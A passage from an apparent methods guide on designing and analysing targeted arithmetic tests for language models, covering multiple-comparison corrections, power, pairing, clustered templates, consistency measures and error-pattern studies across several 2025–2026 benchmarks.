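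Holm's method corrects for this. The researcher sorts the p-values, which are the probabilities in the middle column, from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and so on. The researcher treats the first result that misses its threshold, and all the results after it, as not significant. Here the set with 9 is significant because 0.002 is below 0.005, but the set with 11 is not, because 0.025 is above 0.0056.

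Solving 9 of 20 problems on one topic and 12 of 20 on another is weak evidence that the model is worse at the first. If its true success rate were about 52% on both, its scores on two sets of 20 would differ by three or more in over 40% of runs. The model would have had to solve at least 16 problems in the second set for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Even large benchmarks can produce doubtful rankings. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, would each have been significant if tested alone, but were not after a correction for all 36 pairs of models. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which would probably have been more sensitive.

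The correction should cover every test the researcher ran, including unpublished ones. A researcher who tries 30 topics and reports the worst three should correct for 30 tests.

### Choosing the number of problems in advance

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. To plan a test, the researcher picks the smallest gap worth detecting and calculates how many problems it takes. For two separate sets with true solve rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per set is

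n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. Distinguishing 77% on the control set from 67% on the test set takes about 313 problems in each set by this formula, or 315 by a slightly more exact version. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many.

A test with 20 problems per set would miss the same ten-point gap about nine times out of ten, so finding no significant difference is almost no evidence that the model lacks the weakness. Reporting the interval for the difference is more informative, because it shows how large a weakness the results still allow.

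### Pairing each problem with its control

A researcher can often manage with fewer problems by generating each test problem together with its own control. The two share a template and as many numbers as possible, as with 70002 − 38465 and 79986 − 38465. Suppose a model attempts 100 such pairs:

| | Test problem right | Test problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control right | 62 | 15 |
| Control wrong | 5 | 18 |

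The model solves 77 of the controls and 67 of the test problems. In 80 of the pairs it gets both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't show which kind is harder. McNemar's test uses only the other 20, of which the model solves only the control in 15 and only the test problem in 5. If the suspected factor made no difference, each of these 20 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would have a probability of 0.04. Comparing 77 of 100 with 67 of 100 while ignoring the pairs would give a probability of about 0.12, so the same answers would no longer count as significant.

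Pairing helps because some problems are easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and the variation this causes in the scores cancels within a pair. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions. It works as long as the two models tend to do poorly on the same questions, and the benefit grows with the correlation between their scores.

If D is the share of pairs with different outcomes and δ is the gap to detect, the number of pairs needed is about

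n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²)/δ²

If D is 20% and the gap is ten points, this comes to 149 pairs, less than half of the 313 problems per set needed without pairing. The researcher can estimate D from a pilot study.

### Many versions of one template

A researcher who needs 315 problems might write 20 templates and fill each with 16 different sets of numbers. As with the 50 versions of each GSM-Symbolic question, these 320 problems give less information than 320 unrelated ones. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent problems they are worth:

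n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.5, the 320 problems give only as much information as about 38 independent ones. Writing more templates raises this number, but adding more versions hardly does, since even a million problems from the same 20 templates would be equivalent to no more than 40 independent ones.

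Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score, was 0.86 percentage points when the calculation treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when it grouped the translations of each problem. The 2,500 questions therefore gave a score about as precise as 700 independent questions would. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error.

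This kind of overconfidence may be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

The bootstrap can handle related problems. Długosz and colleagues used it to see how much their result varied, by repeatedly redrawing their questions. With related problems, each draw must take a whole template, with all its versions, instead of a single problem. Chandrahas's library can do this, but the bootstrap is unreliable on small samples, so it needs a good number of templates. With only a handful, it is better to report the gap between test and control problems for each template, so that readers can see whether the gaps agree.

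Grouping is unnecessary if the conclusion concerns only one template. A generator that fills "Compute {a} − {b}" with random numbers produces independent samples of that kind of problem, and 300 of them give a good estimate of its solve rate. However, problems with different wording can still be related, as with the remainder questions that reduce to only eight calculations.

### Asking the same problem again

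Because a model's output is partly random, two sources of chance affect a score: which problems the researcher happened to generate, and how the model happened to answer them. Miller expresses the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, as

(V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the true solve rate varies between problems, W is the average variance of the answers to a single problem, and K is the number of times the model answers each one. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. If the problems' solve rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, W is twice as large as V, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of the variance.

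Adding new problems reduces the uncertainty from both the choice of problems and the variation between repeated answers to the same problem. In one of Miller's examples, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers to each question, it falls to 7.5 points. Using the same number of answers on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2 points. Repeats make sense for a fixed benchmark, where new questions are hard to produce. A generator can produce new problems with almost no effort, so a researcher who wants to estimate a solve rate should usually generate more of them and ask each one once.

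Ten answers to one problem form a group, just as ten versions of a template do. The researcher should first average the scores of the answers to each problem and then calculate the interval from those averages.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove noise, unless the low temperature is itself of interest, because this can change the average score even when the model stays the same. For example, if a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, with solve rates spread evenly between 33% and 100%, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its solve rate becomes 100% on every question where it was above 50%, and zero on the rest. Its average score rises to 75%.

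### Failures that recover on a second try

Repeated runs are also useful for checking whether a failure is stable, but the usual method, which keeps the problems a model fails on every run, also selects some that it can sometimes solve. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 problems. The target model never solves 100 of them, has a 30% chance of solving each of another 300, and always solves the other 600. The researcher runs each problem five times and keeps those with five failures, as Fu and colleagues did. This selects all 100 problems that the model never solves and about 50 of the 300 that it sometimes solves, since the model has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs on any one of them.

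If the model attempts these 150 problems again, it will solve about 15 of them. The solve rate rises from 0% to 10% without any change in the model, an effect called regression to the mean. If the researcher had kept every problem the model failed on a single attempt, there would have been about 310 problems, and the model would have solved about 20% of them on the next attempt.

A developer who trained the model between the two attempts could easily credit the training with the improvement. The developer can avoid this by retesting the untrained model on the same problems and counting only the improvement beyond its retest score.

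The same effect applies to whole topics. If a model's true solve rate is 77% on each of ten topics and each is tested with 20 problems, the lowest score will still be 60% or less about half the time. Reporting only that score would suggest a weakness that doesn't exist. Even when a weakness is real, the set of problems that revealed it probably exaggerates its size.

To confirm a weakness, the researcher needs new problems for both the test set and the control set, generated after fixing the hypothesis. The original problems can't count towards the result, because the researcher chose the topic based on their low score. The new sets should also be large enough to detect a smaller gap than the first one. After a score of 45% against 77%, for example, it would be sensible to plan for a gap of 10 or 15 points instead of 32. The researcher should also fix the number of problems beforehand, since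 adding problems until the difference becomes significant greatly increases the risk of a false alarm.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

An average solve rate can hide how consistent a model is. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 problems, with four attempts at each.

| | Single attempt | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C always solves 90 problems and never solves the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
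| Model D solves every problem 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

Researchers usually write the at-least-once measure for k attempts as pass@k and the every-time measure as passᵏ. If the model solves a problem with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and passᵏ equals pᵏ.

Model C's ten failures may have a common cause, and a researcher could look for it and generate more problems like them. Model D can solve every problem but sometimes makes mistakes, so its failures in any single run are a random selection, and a pattern in them would probably be a coincidence. Someone who can check answers and try again will do better with Model D, while someone who must always rely on the first answer will do better with Model C, at least on the kinds of problems it is known to solve.

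The every-time score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. Model D would get 16 attempts in a row right only 19% of the time. A published every-time score means little unless the paper also reports k.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four. Each family began with one seed prompt, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The other three prompts change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

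The main measure is family pass⁴. Faisal explains that a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers. The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or code. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt, but their family pass⁴ scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the corresponding at-least-once measure.

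A stricter measure always gives a lower score, so the drop from about 97% to 85.8% is less alarming than it sounds. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4% of the families, so its errors were concentrated in a small number of them, which makes it more like Model C than Model D. Those few families are a good place to look for specific weaknesses.

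The scores also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to expose failures, but the scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general. The selection also puts those five models at some disadvantage, because a chance failure by one of them could be enough to keep a seed.

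People aren't perfectly consistent on these questions either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, even though at least three of four raters had to get a seed right for it to be included. A person who had to give 16 right answers per family might well score below 85.8%.

The benchmark is of little use for testing arithmetic, because its category for general arithmetic and calculation contains only three families, or 12 prompts. Another eight families involve manipulating symbols by rule. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that draws whole families. This is the right method for related prompts, but no method can give a precise result with only three families. A model that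 passed all three would have a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%.

A tester can use generated problems to apply the same measure to a single suspected weakness. To test borrowing across zeros, each family could contain four subtractions with the same pattern of zeros and borrows but different digits, plus four matched controls. A hundred such families, with four attempts at each problem, would require 3,200 short answers. The results would show whether the model fails the same families every time or makes occasional mistakes across all of them, and whether it is less consistent on the test problems than on the controls.

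## Finding the cause from the wrong answers

A model may do badly on a set of problems for reasons other than the difficulty the set is named after. For example, problems labelled "carrying" may also have larger digits, longer text or less familiar notation than the comparison problems, and any of these could cause the errors.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, on additions of two, four and six digits. Sums with a carry in every column were the easiest, with accuracies of 96.8% to 100% across the three stages, although they should have been the hardest if carrying caused the errors. The hardest sums, with accuracies of 65.6% to 73.8%, had digits that suggest carries but don't form a long chain.

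The choice of sums may explain part of this. Dalton used 128 sums of each length but counted only 98 different ones, even at six digits, where random sums almost never repeat. There were 64 random sums and four special sets of 16. If two of those sets each consisted of one sum repeated 16 times, there would be 64 + 16 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 98 different sums. One of the four-digit sums was 9999 + 1. If that was the sum with a carry in every column, the model only had to know which number follows 9999.

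Notation also affected the results. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits, the accuracy of the final training stage fell from 85.9% to 56.3%, although the prompt explained the bars. This comparison is also imperfect, because the sums with bars were a separate random sample that didn't include the easy special sets.

### Evidence for a cause

A matched control narrows the possible causes. A researcher can also remove the suspected cause and see whether the errors disappear, as Singh and Strouse did when they used commas to line up the tokens of long numbers.

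Wrong answers can also provide evidence if the hypothesis predicts their form, such as the result of forgetting a single borrow in a subtraction. The researcher should write down the predicted form before looking at the answers and work out how often other kinds of error would produce it by chance.

### Two kinds of error in long addition

Bie and colleagues used this last approach in *AI-rithmetic*, which is a good model to follow. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 additions of two numbers of that length, and they gave all 10,000 problems to each model with the instruction "Write just the answer." Their grader removed commas and accepted a response if any number in it was correct. If the sum was 1234, it would accept "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999", so strict formatting rules can't explain many of the failures.

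They then looked for two mistakes that people also make in long addition. In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. They tried every shift of up to ten places in either direction and checked whether the model's answer began with the same six digits as one of the shifted sums. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

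In a *close carry* error, the model gets a borderline carry wrong. In 246 + 353 = 599, the tens column adds up to 9, one short of a carry, so a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 6. In 247 + 353 = 600, the tens column adds up to 10 with the carry from the units, and a model that misses the carry starts with 5. The test finds the first wrong digit from the left. It counts the answer as a close carry error if that digit is one too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, or if the digit is one too low and that column adds up to 10.

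About 20% of columns are borderline in this sense. If a model's first wrong digit were off by one in a random direction at a random place, it would pass this test about one time in ten. The observed shares are much higher:

| Model | Errors of either kind | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
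| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Only 543 responses passed the tests for both kinds of error, compared with 8,081 that passed only the misalignment test and 9,347 that passed only the close-carry test.

Some of the remaining errors were *runaway* answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. Others may be misalignments that the test missed, because an answer won't match if the model shifts a number and also makes another mistake within the first six digits. The shares mostly describe long numbers, because the models made most of their mistakes on them.

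### Do tokens cause the misalignment?

When the models misaligned the numbers, the most common shift was three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models. These shifts match the number of digits in each model's full token, which suggests that the models misalign numbers by whole tokens.

GPT-5's higher accuracy at lengths divisible by three fits this explanation, because other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. A general difficulty with long numbers would not produce this pattern. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude rose and fell in the same three-digit cycle, but those of the three models with single-digit tokens did not.

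However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues therefore suggest that long tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that groups of unequal length weaken this benefit. The six models differ in many ways besides their tokens, so adding commas to GPT-5's problems would be a more direct test.

These results also show why inferring a cause from the type of task is risky. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) divides failures with numbers into two classes, misreading what a numeral stands for and carrying out a procedure badly, and puts failures on longer numbers in the second. But if GPT-5 loses its place because of how its input splits the digits, many of its failures on long additions belong at least partly in the first class.

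### Why borderline carries fail

To explain the close carry errors, Bie and colleagues propose that the model gets each borderline carry wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It would then get a sum with n borderline carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

To test this, they used sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long, and chose p for each model to match its overall error rate. Because p was fitted this way, only the position of the first error can provide evidence for the account. If p is constant, the probability that a model gets exactly i borderline carries right before its first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. A model that gradually lost track would make its first error later than this predicts. The observed positions were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline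 carry.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for why these carries are difficult. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to judge whether a carry will arrive before it has written the digits that produce it. They describe what arrives from the right as a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In their account, the model estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds, so it is most likely to go wrong when Φ is close to a whole number.

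They tested this with Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was near 1 or 2 and rare halfway between them. A curve based on a typical estimation error of 0.05 accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate.

For two numbers, Bie and colleagues' borderline carries are exactly the columns in which Φ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The two accounts differ within that range. In 350 + 241, Φ for the hundreds digit is 0.91, and in 357 + 242 it is 0.99. If p is constant, a mistake is equally likely in both sums. With an estimation error of 0.05, the chance of a mistake would be about 4% in the first and 42% in the second. Those percentages come from Qwen3-4B's results on much longer sums, and these two would be easy for most models. A generator could produce long sums that differ only in how close Φ is to 1, and the results would show which account fits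 a given model better.

Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's internal state towards a higher or lower carry, which changed the digit it was most likely to output. A smaller push was enough when the state was already close to the boundary, as their account predicts.

In another experiment, the researchers read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal state and calculated each digit from the two. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Using the true carry instead raised the figure to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, which suggests that the carry is the weak point. But they got the carry by estimating Φ and rounding down, which was right 92.1% of the time in a separate check, while reading the carry directly was right 96.8% of the time. Some of the apparent weakness may therefore come from how they read the state.

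A simple classifier could read carries from Olmo's internal state, but Dalton's attempts to change them there mostly failed. When Dalton replaced parts of that state with parts from a matched sum with the opposite carry, the model from the final training stage gave the predicted answer in only 12.5% of cases with one method and never with another. The model may store carries in a more complicated form than these methods can change, or it may not use the information that the classifier found. Being able to read a quantity inside a model is therefore only weak evidence that the quantity causes the model's answer.

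### Written steps, code and newer models

*AI-rithmetic* reports results for models told to give only an answer. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that was significantly better, but asking for written steps can help some models. In Dalton's tests, written steps raised the accuracy of the final Olmo stage from 86.9% to 93.1%. Accuracy at the previous stage fell by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. Both comparisons exclude sums on which the model never finished its response.

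Code execution had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code was the only system in *AI-rithmetic* whose accuracy did not drop significantly on long numbers. This shows that the model could copy the two numbers into a program, and that its difficulty was mainly with the addition.

There is some evidence that models released since then calculate better. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check that its author updated in June 2026, gives models seven multiplications, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025.

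That comparison is weak evidence, because the answer key for the hardest problem was wrong in 2025. The programming language JavaScript had rounded the product, so the check would have marked an exact answer wrong. The author corrected the key but didn't rerun the older models. The numbers are also so regular that their product may well appear in training text. And seven multiplications are little evidence of how well a model adds 80-digit numbers. Generating new sums and running the two tests again would show whether a current model still makes the errors reported in *AI-rithmetic*.

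### Multiplication errors that preserve parity

An explanation that works for addition may not work for multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models. The problems included every pair of one- and two-digit numbers, plus random samples of up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign.

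They first tried Wen and colleagues' account on products of two-digit numbers. For Qwen3.5-2B, the predicted curve fitted worse than a flat line. One likely reason is that multiplication involves adding several partial products, so Φ can reach 17 for 99 × 99, compared with less than 3 when adding three numbers.

Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both even or both odd). For 47 × 38, which is 1786, a typical wrong answer would be 1766 or 1746 rather than 1776. Random errors would preserve parity only about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one.

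This baseline has to be checked for each column. Most products are even, and so were most of the model's units digits, which raises the expected rate of preserved parity in the units column to 79.1%. The observed rate there, 89.8% of errors, is therefore less striking than it looks.

In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one (64% and 85%), as they were in addition. The model therefore seems to make different kinds of errors in different parts of the same answer, although only the largest products have digits in those columns.

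The pattern doesn't hold for all models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits that preserve parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Single-digit tokens are not enough to produce the pattern. Gemma has them too but didn't show the pattern, and neither did Llama, even when spaces forced it to read one digit at a time. Both models were much less accurate than the Qwen models, so they may have been guessing more often.

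Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models track whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than they track the digit itself. But when only the tens digit is wrong and its parity is right, the answer is off by a multiple of 20. The model might instead compute the product's remainder on division by 20 correctly and estimate its size only roughly. Comparing the remainders of the wrong and right answers for several divisors would help show what the model gets right.

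A distinctive error can also fit more than one explanation. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) treats multiplication errors that are multiples of 10, up to 100, as indirect evidence that a model uses something like long multiplication, because people make such errors when they multiply by hand. But any method can produce an answer in which only the tens digit is wrong, and that answer will always be off by a multiple of 10. In Qwen3.5-2B, errors of 20 and 40 seem to be more typical than errors of 10, and a single missed carry into the tens column would not produce that pattern.

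Bolton and colleagues also found that accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. This result, too, links accuracy to a label and doesn't show that carrying causes the errors, because problems with more carries can also differ in other ways. Their example with many carries, 99 × 55, has larger digits than their example with none, 40 × 22, which also contains a zero.

### Separating slips from faulty reasoning in word problems

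*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) introduces GSM-Ranges to distinguish calculation errors from faulty reasoning in word problems.

The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used them to generate 5,000 problems at each of six levels of number size. The first level keeps the same number of digits as the original, and the sixth uses numbers from one million to ten million. In multiplications, they enlarged only one factor to keep the answer manageable.

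When a model's final answer is wrong, GPT-4o translates the written solution into a short Python program, and the computer runs it. Suppose a problem asks for the total of Natalia's 48 clips in April and half as many in May. If a model writes "48/2 = 24, and 48 + 24 = 62", the program calculates the correct answer, 72, so the model made an arithmetic error. If the model writes "48 × 2 = 96, and 48 + 96 = 144", the program also gives 144, so the model's reasoning was wrong.

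GPT-4o is given the numbers from the question so that it can correct copying mistakes. It is not given the full question because, with it, GPT-4o tended to repair faulty reasoning as it translated. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 classifications by hand and found 197 correct.

| Model | Faulty reasoning, level 1 | Faulty reasoning, level 6 | Slips, level 1 | Slips, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
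| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |

For most models, larger numbers mainly caused more slips. Llama's plain solve rate would have fallen from 84% to 12%, and a reader might have concluded that the model could no longer understand the stories. The reasoning model o3-mini, tested on only 100 problems per level, made at most two slips at any level, but its average response grew from 288 to 580 tokens as the numbers got larger.

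Faulty reasoning also became more common in every model in the table except GPT-4o, although the required steps never changed. The classifier might explain a little of this. If GPT-4o mistranslates a sound solution, the program gives a wrong answer, which is then counted as faulty reasoning. This can happen more often when there are more wrong answers. At an error rate of 1.5%, it would account for at most about one point of Llama's 4.9-point rise and of Gemma's 14.2-point rise. The stories also become implausible, with a teacher who gives 3,124,213 dance classes a day, and this is a confound.

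The models could usually still find the right reasoning if they had enough attempts. Gemma's reasoning was correct on 59% of level 6 problems when it tried each one once. With 48 attempts per problem, at least one attempt had correct reasoning on 94% of them, about the same as at level 1. Larger numbers therefore seem to make a model less likely to find the right approach, though it still can. However, 48 attempts also give it many chances to find that approach by luck.

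Shrestha and colleagues also took the calculations that models had got wrong and asked each one again without the story. The models did much better, which the researchers take as evidence that the story interferes with the arithmetic. But some of the improvement is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers retested only calculations that the models had failed. Asking the same calculations again in a reworded story would give a fair comparison.

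*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) describes a similar classifier. A language model replaces the numbers in a solution with letters, and a program compares the resulting formula with the correct one. Across six models, slips accounted for 25% of the errors on the original GSM8K questions, 59% with new numbers up to 99, and 71.6% with new numbers up to 9,999.

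Faulty reasoning also rose, from 9.9% of all solutions on the original questions to 19.2% with the largest numbers. But in a preliminary test, the conversion to letters succeeded only about 90% of the time. If most of the failed conversions made sound reasoning look faulty, they would account for about half of this rise. The conversion may also have made some faulty reasoning look sound, because Yang and colleagues let the converting model see the question, which Shrestha and colleagues had avoided.

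A researcher can do without a classifier by asking for the two parts separately. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave models a word problem with a letter for each quantity and asked for a formula. The models then had to use their own formula on a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It used 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most extreme numbers. A program could check both parts. However, asking for a formula may change how a model approaches the problem.

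### What a perfect score shows

Barman and colleagues argue that solving every problem in a test doesn't prove a model has learned the rule. They base this on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, ordinary addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and their past answers give no reason to prefer either. Some other rule will always fit the examples too, however many there are.

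A test of addition contains a finite list of examples, so a model can get a perfect score and still fail on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B, a French open-weight model, on sums with up to 30 digits, and it solved 98.6% of new sums in that range. It solved 13.6% of sums with one or two more digits and 2.3% of those with three or four more. In other models, some changes to how the model represents numbers or positions made the drop smaller, but none removed it.

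A right answer also doesn't show how the model got it. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B was given a rule for adding column by column and told to write out every intermediate state. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the states were correct in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, it may have used a different method that works, or made a mistake only in writing out the states.

One objection is that the puzzle applies equally to people, whose past sums are finite too. Barman and colleagues reply that other people keep correcting a speaker who strays from the rule, while a model in a test faces only a fixed list of answers. But this dispute is about what makes 125 the right answer. A tester already knows that 125 is right and wants to predict whether the model will keep giving right answers. The collapse on longer numbers is evidence about that, whatever one thinks of Kripke's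 argument. It may not be a failure to learn the rule, since Barman and colleagues concede that their models might have had trouble representing longer numbers.

A test can't rule out every alternative to addition, but most alternatives are as arbitrary as quus. It can rule out the plausible ones if it includes problems on which their answers would differ from the correct sums. For a model with three-digit tokens, these are problems with numbers whose lengths are not multiples of three. For the account of Wen and colleagues, they are sums in which Φ is just above or below a whole number. Three hundred random sums may contain few of the hardest cases, and even a perfect score on them is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1% on other sums from the same generator.

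When problems are small, a tester can check every case. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* proposes reporting a model's *zero-error horizon*, the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. This measure is demanding, because a model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 problems without an error. If a model gets every multiplication up to 12 × 12 right, no case in that range remains untested for that prompt and those settings, but the result doesn't show what the model will do with 13 × 12.

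## How the method compares with other ways of building tests

A targeted test shows whether one suspected factor makes a model fail. Researchers also build mathematics tests to find out how hard a problem a model can solve, where it fails, which of several models is strongest, and whether a model can combine skills it already has. Each purpose needs different problems, and a test built for one purpose can give misleading results when used for another.

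### Problems written by experts

To find the limit of a model's ability, researchers usually ask mathematicians for problems that current models can't solve. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, most of them during a three-day workshop in May. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models solved it. Models then attempted the whole set in four stages:

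| Date | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 2, with extended thinking | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 7 newer models in 9 versions | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Whether a question counts as unsolved depends on the number of attempts and the amount of computation as well as on the model. The first three stages took less than three weeks, so the fall from 41 unsolved questions to 2 mostly reflects more attempts and more computation, plus web search and code for one model. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 attempts, but only 27 every time. In May, weaker models with 20 attempts had already solved two of the four questions that every newer model failed in September.

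Some failures had little to do with mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. Without it, the model often used up its tokens on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer at all to 16 questions. (It also ran at a higher effort setting when it had the interpreter, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.)

Expert-written sets can also quickly become too easy for models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* contains 43 research problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of that name, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The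 model also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Epoch AI's later *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. But a model could find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. One earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Without a matched control, the score can't distinguish a failure to find a proof from a failure to write it in Lean.

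### Searching for failures

A developer with no explanation in mind for a model's errors can search directly for problems it gets wrong. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose what to test next. Other models' results show which questions models tend to get wrong together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these results to predict a failure score between about 0 and 1 for every untested question, with a measure of uncertainty. Each new result changes the predictions for related questions.

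To look for failures, ProEval predicts a score for each question, with higher scores meaning that the model is more likely to fail. It skips questions that score below a threshold and tests the most uncertain of the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three questions have predictions of 0.9 ± 0.05, 0.6 ± 0.3 and 0.2 ± 0.4. In the simplest setting, ProEval picks the second. The model will almost certainly fail the first, so testing it would add little information, and the model can probably solve the third.

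ProEval can also produce new problems. It chooses a topic with a slot-machine formula similar to HypoGeniC's, then gives a language model some questions that the target will probably fail and prompts it to write a harder one of the same kind on that topic. Choosing a topic keeps the problems varied, because a model shown problems about counting apples tends to write more of them. Huang and colleagues report that ProEval found failures about two to five times as often as other methods in which a language model writes the problems.

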